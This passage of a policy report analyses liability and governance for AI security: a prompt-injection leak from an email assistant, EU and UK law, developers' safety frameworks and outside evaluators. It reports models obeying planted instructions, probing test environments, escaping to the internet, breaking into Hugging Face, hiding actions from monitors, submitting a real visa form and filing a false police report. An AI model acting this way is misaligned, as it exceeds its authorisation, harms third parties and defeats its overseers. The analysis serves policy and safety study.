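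The next table applies the four guides to the email assistant's leak, in which the model followed instructions that a stranger had hidden in an email.

| Part of the leak | NCSC and CISA | UK government | CoSAI | BSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model obeyed planted text | The provider reduces the risk where possible and warns users of the rest | The developer tells the deployer about threats it can't resolve, and the deployer tells users | The model's developer is accountable for the weakness and for documenting it | The developer can describe its model's design and training |
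| The assistant could open files and send mail | The provider restricts possible actions and makes the safest settings the default | Developer and deployer both keep permissions to what the job needs | The application's builder controls access, and the deployer decides which data the assistant may use | The deployer knows the use best and arranges human oversight |
| The stranger's email entered the context | The provider checks and cleans inputs | Everyone with access to the inputs checks them | It depends on the type of service | No specific rule |
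| Customers lost their privacy | The provider plans for incidents and gives its customers logs at no extra charge | Developer and deployer should help the people affected | The deployer maintains procedures for responding | The deployer handles complaints |

Under all four, the company has a large share of the work. It both built and used the assistant, so it fills two of the four roles in CoSAI's example of such a leak. It had to decide whether the assistant needed to send customer files at all.

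The guides differ most over who is responsible for the model's remaining weakness. NCSC and CISA hold the supplier responsible because customers can't inspect the model. BSA argues that customers bear much of the responsibility, since the developer can't see how they use the model. BSA's members sell software, so they gain if customers take on more duties, but its argument is sound for permissions. It is weaker for the model's tendency to obey planted text, because only the developer can measure that tendency across many customers and train the model to reduce it.

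Shared duties create another problem, because each party may assume that the other has acted. Under the UK code, for example, both the developer and the deployer must limit permissions. CoSAI's rule of one accountable party is meant to prevent this, but CoSAI does not always apply it to retrieved documents, which is where the attack entered. The customer is accountable for those documents if it runs everything itself, and the application's developer is accountable if the customer buys a finished product. For an application built on somebody else's platform, the case closest to the email assistant, CoSAI's table lists accountability only as "Shared".

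None of the guides does much for the customer whose file leaked. Under the UK code, deployers choose controls according to cost and their own tolerance for risk, but a company may tolerate a risk that falls mainly on other people. The code also recommends that contracts with users cover help after an incident, but the customer isn't a user of the assistant. CoSAI states that it leaves liability to regulation, contracts and company policy.

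### Contracts and carelessness

The company's contract with the developer probably determines most of what each can claim from the other. Suppose the company pays $20,000 a year for access to the model, and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, as is common. If the leak costs the company $500,000, it can recover at most $20,000 from the developer. The customer hasn't signed that contract, but she may have a claim under her own contract with the company, for example if it promised to keep her records confidential.

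Someone with no contract can sue for negligence. Broadly, she must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused her loss. The company would have trouble defending an assistant that could send any file to any address without approval, because published guidance had warned against such permissions for years. A claim against the developer would be harder if the company had ignored the developer's warning. Courts are also often reluctant to compensate purely financial loss in negligence cases, and that may be the only loss the customer can prove.

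An AI system can't be a defendant because it isn't a legal person. English law makes employers liable for some wrongs that their employees commit. According to a group of legal experts cited in HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, this rule doesn't extend to an AI system's actions, for the same reason, but an employer may still be liable if an employee uses AI carelessly.

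Some defendants have tried to blame the AI system itself. In a case that CoSAI also cites, Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about the airline's bereavement fares. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about $812.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, rules out this kind of defence. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove her case, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another party was at fault. After the email leak, the company couldn't argue that the assistant had acted autonomously, but it could blame the developer, and the developer could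 blame the company's permissions. AB 316 doesn't determine how liability is divided between them.

### Software as a product in the European Union

Product liability depends on whether a product was unsafe, however careful its maker was. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and makes clear that software is a product, even when it runs on the supplier's servers. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to do so. The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

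Even so, most of the harm from the email leak falls outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work. The thief copied the customer's file without damaging it. The directive leaves data leaks to data-protection law, and a loss of privacy or money isn't enough for a claim by itself. A customer might have a claim if the leak made them ill, because injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. For similar reasons, Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) concludes that online software sold purely to businesses is largely outside the new rules.

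Suppose a woman uses an AI assistant at home, and an instruction planted by an attacker makes it delete her family photographs. If a court found the assistant defective, its maker would owe her the cost of recovering them. The maker couldn't reduce that sum by blaming the attacker or pointing to its terms of service. A warning also can't make a defective product safe. This liability is much stricter than the voluntary guides, which mostly expect a developer to warn its customers about weaknesses it can't remove.

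The maker would have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. That is unlikely to help here, because prompt injection is well known, and the defence does not cover known defects, even those that nobody can fix. The maker has a better argument that the assistant is not defective. The test is the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the maker could argue that nobody is entitled to expect an assistant to resist every planted instruction. The rules are too new for courts to have settled this.

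If the model was also defective, the woman could claim the full amount from either the assistant's maker or the model's developer, and leave them to divide it. The developer could avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the assistant's design, for example because it let the assistant delete files without asking.

The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but a directive generally binds private companies only through national law. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reported on 3 November that only Hungary and Croatia had finished passing their national laws. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although the responsible department expected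 to meet the deadline. The national versions also differ. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for presuming a defect, which helps claimants.

Older software stays under the 1985 rules, but Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update may bring it under the new ones. This exception could matter a great deal because developers update models so often.

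The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, but withdrew it in 2025. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) explains that this leaves most other questions of liability to national law. In Britain, the Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which opened in October 2026, proposes treating software and AI systems as products. Its final report is due in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate.

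### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions, which keeps the total cost of accidents and their prevention as low as possible.

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells its model to 1,000 deployers, each with a 2% annual chance of a leak that costs $500,000. The expected annual loss is $10,000 per deployer, or $10 million in total. The developer can spend $3 million a year on a fix that halves the risk. Each deployer can spend $2,000 a year on permission limits that cut its risk by 80%. If the developer and all the deployers act, the fix halves the 20% of the risk that remains after the limits.

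| Measures taken | Total cost with 1,000 deployers | Total cost with 10,000 deployers |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10m in losses | $100m in losses |
| Developer's fix | $3m + $5m in losses = $8m | $3m + $50m in losses = $53m |
| Deployers' limits | $2m + $2m in losses = $4m | $20m + $20m in losses = $40m |
| Both | $5m + $1m in losses = $6m | $23m + $10m in losses = $33m |

Once every deployer has set limits, adding the developer's fix costs $3 million and prevents an average of $1,000 in further losses per deployer, so it pays for itself above 3,000 deployers. With 1,000 deployers, the fix would prevent only another $1 million in losses, so the limits alone are best. With 10,000, it would prevent another $10 million, so both measures are worth having. The developer of a popular model should therefore do more than the developer of a model with few deployers, even if their models are equally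 weak.

American judges sometimes use a similar comparison to decide whether someone was negligent. Under a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a person is negligent if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. A deployer fails this test if it saves $2,000 by leaving out limits that would have prevented $8,000 in expected losses.

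### Where the calculation can mislead

The answer depends heavily on the limits costing only $2,000. If an employee must also spend an hour a day checking and sending drafts, at $50 an hour for 250 days, the limits cost another $12,500. That is more than the $8,000 they save, and the developer's fix becomes the better choice even with 1,000 deployers. The answer also depends on the assumption that the two measures stop different attacks. If the fix stops only attacks that the limits would also stop, it adds nothing for any deployer that already has limits.

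The example also assumes that deployers know the risk. A deployer that puts the chance of a leak below 0.5% a year will think the limits cost more than they save. If fewer than half of the 1,000 deployers set limits, the developer's fix becomes worth its $3 million. The developer probably knows more about the risk than any single deployer, because it can test the model and collect reports from all of them. Requiring it to publish its findings may cost less than making it pay for every leak.

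Developers, deployers and users could in principle agree on the right precautions whatever the law said, but they may fail to fund even a worthwhile fix. Suppose a fix costs $3 million and would save each of 10,000 deployers $1,000. Split evenly, it would cost each deployer $300, so all of them should be willing to pay. But no single deployer would spend $3 million to save $1,000, and few are large enough to negotiate special terms. The developer could add $300 to its price, but if customers can't tell whether the fix works, a rival can leave it out and charge less. If a contract also caps the developer's liability, the developer has little reason left to pay for the fix.

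Harm to outsiders changes the result most. Suppose the deployer bears only $100,000 of each $500,000 loss, and the people whose files leak bear the rest. The limits then save the deployer an average of $1,600 a year but cost $2,000, so a deployer that considers only its own money won't set them, even though they would prevent an average of $8,000 a year in total losses. If the deployer had to compensate those people in full and could afford to, its interests would match theirs. A small firm that would go bankrupt after one leak has less to fear from a large claim, so liability works better when such firms have to carry insurance.

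The example supports making deployers responsible for permissions, and developers responsible for what they disclose and for fixes that are worth their cost across all their customers. It doesn't justify making a victim work out which of them could have prevented her loss at lower cost. Under the European Union's approach, she doesn't have to, because she can claim in full from any liable party. The companies have the records and lawyers to argue afterwards about how much of the compensation each should bear.

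### When nobody can recall the model

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. If only 30% of the 1,000 deployers in the example install the fix, it prevents $1.5 million of the $10 million in losses, which is half of what the fix costs.

UK government guidance makes some allowance for this. The code requires security updates only "where possible" and requires contingency plans for systems that updates can't reach. Developers must also publish a fingerprint for each component they release, so that users can check that their copy is unaltered. A deployer that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model has to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add its own protection. CoSAI goes further and makes a deployer that runs a model on rented servers fully responsible for the model's safety and security. That is reasonable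 for permissions and monitoring, but such a deployer may be unable to find a backdoor even with access to the weights.

Under the European Union's directive, developers are not liable for defects in free and open-source software that they supply outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for them. The company may also count as a model's manufacturer if it substantially modifies the model and then puts it on the market.

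The liability exemption for open-source software applies less clearly to a large developer that gives its weights away. It covers software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may freely use, change and pass on, but some open-weight licences restrict use, and many developers publish the weights without the training data or code. Supplying something free of charge can also be a commercial activity, for instance as part of a promotion, so a developer that releases a model to attract customers to its paid services might be liable. Courts have had little chance to decide this.

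The directive also ties much of a manufacturer's continuing liability to its control over the product. A manufacturer that can still supply updates may be liable for failing to provide a necessary security fix, but not when the owner chooses not to install one. For open-weight models, this makes the developer's conduct before release more important.

Deliberate misuse is the hardest case. Someone who retrains an open-weight model and runs it to write fraudulent letters is developer, deployer and user at once. No other company operates the model for them, and the victim may never find the sender. One response is to make the original developer pay for foreseeable misuse. This would encourage caution, but it could also stop small developers and universities from publishing models that researchers and honest companies use far more often than criminals do. A narrower rule would hold developers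 responsible only for how carefully they decided to release a model, given what they could have learned by testing it. If the developer had been careful, victims would then go uncompensated unless a public fund or insurance covered them. The directive allows member states to set up such funds for people hurt by defective products when nobody liable can pay, but an open-weight model that does exactly what a criminal asks may not be defective.

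## Safety rules that developers set for themselves, and who checks them

AI developers decide for themselves whether to keep training a model and whether to release it. Several frontier developers have published rules for these decisions, known as safety frameworks. A framework sets a capability threshold, which is a level of some dangerous ability at which the developer promises to act. It also describes how the ability is tested, what safeguards and security a model past the threshold needs, and who decides whether those protections are good enough.

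In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared developers' safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves as it learns. He argued that research on AI risk could take decades to mature, so companies should try out rules now and expect to revise them. But a company can also revise a rule because following it has become expensive.

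### How OpenAI's framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three of them: making biological or chemical weapons, attacking computers, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model at the High threshold would make an existing danger much worse, and OpenAI promises not to release it without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical threshold would create a new kind of danger. It also needs safeguards during development, because a thief or the model itself could do harm before its release.

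The decision goes through five steps.

1. Testers run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might get past its refusals. For each test, OpenAI sets a score in advance that would suggest the model has reached a threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews the results. It can ask for a closer study by experts or outside testers before judging whether the model has crossed the threshold.
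3. If it has, staff write a report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends whether to go ahead, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and reverse it.

The group weighs other evidence along with the test scores. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without them. OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, keep its own protection stronger than the rival's, and conclude that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise.

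The board committee is therefore the only body in this process that doesn't answer to the chief executive. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure on the condition that its directors, including those on the committee, consider only the company's mission to benefit all of humanity when deciding safety and security matters.

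### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out such abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release.

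OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and set out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this test, Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also found a way to run commands on a computer whose browser had merely opened a file.

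The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But it was still rewriting the document in August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, then continued with smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

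OpenAI can argue that it kept its rule, because it had put safeguards in place by the time it made the designation. But the rule was written to stop work, and in practice it only slowed it, since some work on Astra continued during the weeks when OpenAI couldn't rule out that the rule applied. The September announcement also describes measures for one model rather than a general standard that an outsider could apply to the next.

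Astra's safeguards seem to be an improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI relies on classifiers and account checks to catch the rest. OpenAI also gave both models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face attack, in a simulated environment surrounded by security systems that the models might be tempted to break into. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but Anthropic's reruns showed that a model may behave differently when it judges its surroundings to be simulated.

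OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It also warned that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

The announcement doesn't name who made the designation or approved the release. Under the framework, both decisions belonged to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he had chosen, and the board committee could have reversed either one. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic as its Head of Preparedness (The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*), would have made them only if Altman had delegated them.

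### Weaker promises, real pauses

OpenAI had already loosened its framework once. The 2023 version gave each model a risk score that took its safeguards into account. OpenAI could sell only models that scored "medium" or below, and could further develop only those that scored "high" or below, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). The 2025 version replaced these limits with a test of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is harder for an outsider to check.

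Anthropic gave up a more important promise on 24 February 2026, when a rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The policy had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a pause by one developer achieves less if its rivals carry on. But a developer is most tempted to cut corners in a close race, which is when the old promise would have mattered most. Under the policy's 2024 version, Anthropic's board had to approve any change in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company.

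Both companies nevertheless stopped or delayed important work later that year.

| Developer | What it stopped or delayed | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber abilities |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
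| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days from September | A model in training got onto the internet |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Its own models' break-ins |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training for new frontier models | Six weeks | No particular incident, according to Anthropic |

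OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the August pause. The company used the time to isolate its training systems and expand its monitoring. Under the new rules, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests a serious breach and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to stop the activity. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took hours to spread through its systems, so a one-hour limit could have reduced the spread. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used for the activity it covers.

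The new isolation soon failed when, on 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI says it can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

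OpenAI presented the pauses and the shelving as company decisions, without naming who made them. Under its framework, they would again have fallen to the chief executive or a designate, and the board committee could have overruled them. Anthropic also made its own decisions, subject to its board. Both companies lost time against commercial competitors, which is good evidence that they took the risks seriously. But the company that ordered each pause also decided when it was safe to end it.

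OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it could not tell whether other developers were applying comparable standards. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that developers agree on common limits and prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model exceeds a limit. They would measure a model's ability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that developers' perplexity figures are hard to compare, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

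### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI.

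Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour and to keep them from breaking into computer systems. It also promised to have an internal team check that these controls work and an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them. An independent committee of the company's board is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump called the approach "self-policing". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, so each company chooses its own auditor. The commitments, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), don't require a company to delay a release until the auditor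 is satisfied. The signatories did accept that it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law later.

Most of the six companies had made similar promises before. In July 2023, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were among seven companies that gave the White House eight voluntary commitments, including better testing and more openness about risks. A year later, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) found that the companies were doing more to look for flaws in their models, but found no meaningful transparency or accountability. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University doubted whether anyone could tell which improvements the companies would have made anyway.

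The new accord has at least gained deadlines. Government officials met all six companies on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to set up the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for their controls by 31 December. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The White House said only that the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by that date.

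### What outsiders can examine

Unless a developer publishes its weights, outsiders need its permission to look beyond what any customer can see.

| Outside check | Access | Who grants it | Who pays | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US government institutes | Models, sometimes before release | The developer, by voluntary agreement | Their governments | No |
| Bounty hunters | A public product or published weights | The developer, which sets the rules | The developer, through prizes | No |
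| METR at OpenAI and Anthropic | Agreed models, records and staff | The developer | METR's donors, with free use of models from developers | No |
| Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Selected models, data and staff | OpenAI | Unclear | No |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No |

The government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), take no money from developers but depend on them for access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. The institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of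 government evals* (2026), so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. A draft had allowed 90 days for the review, but the signed order cut this to 30 after industry objected, according to PPC Land (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Thirty days should be long enough for a test like the one on GPT-5.5, if the developer supplies the version it will release.

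More time and access would not solve every problem with safety testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to learn much from a test about how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said results become less accurate as tests move from single models to groups of agents.

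A bounty brings in many more testers, who can report flaws that a small team would miss. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for new flaws in two open-weight models. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, welcomed the contest but asked who decides which risks matter and what counts as evidence. She also pointed out that OpenAI could no longer withdraw the models, so if someone found a serious flaw, it could warn users but not protect them. With a hosted model, the developer can act on a report within hours. OpenAI says that it is working with other companies on a common way to rate jailbreaks and that a team will respond to reports around the clock.

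### Embedded evaluators

Some evaluators now work inside the companies. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI, testing how it monitors its own agents. They examined internal code and documents on computers that stayed in the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose any redactions.

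On 12 September, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do careful work, but it has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

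Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR staff are to have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, except to user data, legal matters and the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can ask for redactions in categories agreed beforehand.

Redactions can still matter a great deal. In November METR published a separate study based on about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic's redactions limited the detail it could give (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement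 printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the same argument would justify withholding much of what a regulator would want to know.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

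The evaluators' access falls well short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support the objection. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that evaluators can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

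Under the contracts, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a conclusion merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its report. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three of them for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

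OpenAI says the agreements also support its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi thinks this claim is plausible and considers all four firms good choices, but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

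## What the law requires and who can enforce it

A developer that breaks a voluntary safety promise risks bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. A statute can also require developers to report, give an official the right to demand records, and impose fines. By December 2026, European Union law did all three for developers of the most capable models. California had a narrower law that relied heavily on rules developers write for themselves. The United States had no comparable federal law.

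### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including software that scores job applicants. Under Article 15, the provider of a high-risk system must make it resilient to attack. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must deal with poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality and adversarial examples, which the article describes as inputs designed to make a model err. A sentence hidden in a CV to win approval fits that description, although the article doesn't mention prompt injection.

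National authorities will enforce Article 15, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They can't do so yet, because the Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. Article 15 probably doesn't apply to the email assistant, because sorting mail and drafting replies aren't on the list of high-risk uses.

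Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The provider must test the model against attack, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents without undue delay, and give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. These duties apply to any provider that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

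The European Commission enforces these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, examine a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has far more access than the evaluators at OpenAI negotiated, and it doesn't need the developer's consent.

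The Act doesn't define adequate cybersecurity. A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in some of the detail, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, each developer should state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers it expects. Insiders and criminals are roughly the attackers that RAND's SL3 describes. A developer that expects state hackers would have trouble justifying a goal that leaves them out, yet Anthropic's August risk report put the most sophisticated state attacks outside the scope of the company's safeguards.

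OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Article 55 still binds Meta, which has to show another way that it complies.

These rules don't fully cover the 2026 break-ins, because the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. After the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission could ask OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells, but would have a weaker basis for asking about the unreleased research model that ran most of the agents.

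The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of hardware and software products, added shorter reporting deadlines on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, and a fuller notice within 72 hours, of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. Both go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The law covers a programming agent that customers install on their own computers, but generally not a model that they reach only through a website. Its wider security requirements start in December 2027.

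### Federal law in the United States

Congress has passed no general law on the safety or security of AI models. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the absence of comprehensive federal legislation on 2 December. Older laws cover parts of the problem, so someone who steals model weights can go to prison for stealing trade secrets or breaking into a computer. But the main federal computer-crime law punishes people who intentionally access a computer, so it is hard to apply to a developer whose agent broke in without being told to.

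President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate policy. Jay Clayton chairs it, and its vice-chairs are Federal Trade Commission (FTC) head Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and defence official Emil Michael. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until around 12 February 2027, to make recommendations. At that meeting it also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It did not discuss new laws or rules.

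The charter limits what the Force can do. Officials said the Force would leave industry mainly responsible for managing AI risk, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The Force is to review how companies report hacks and other incidents, then recommend improvements that agencies can make under their existing powers. The charter allows the president's advisers to continue beyond 120 days or hand their work to an agency.

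The Force's first case concerned visa applications submitted by an Anthropic model. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. Anthropic also confirmed another incident, in which Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a killing.

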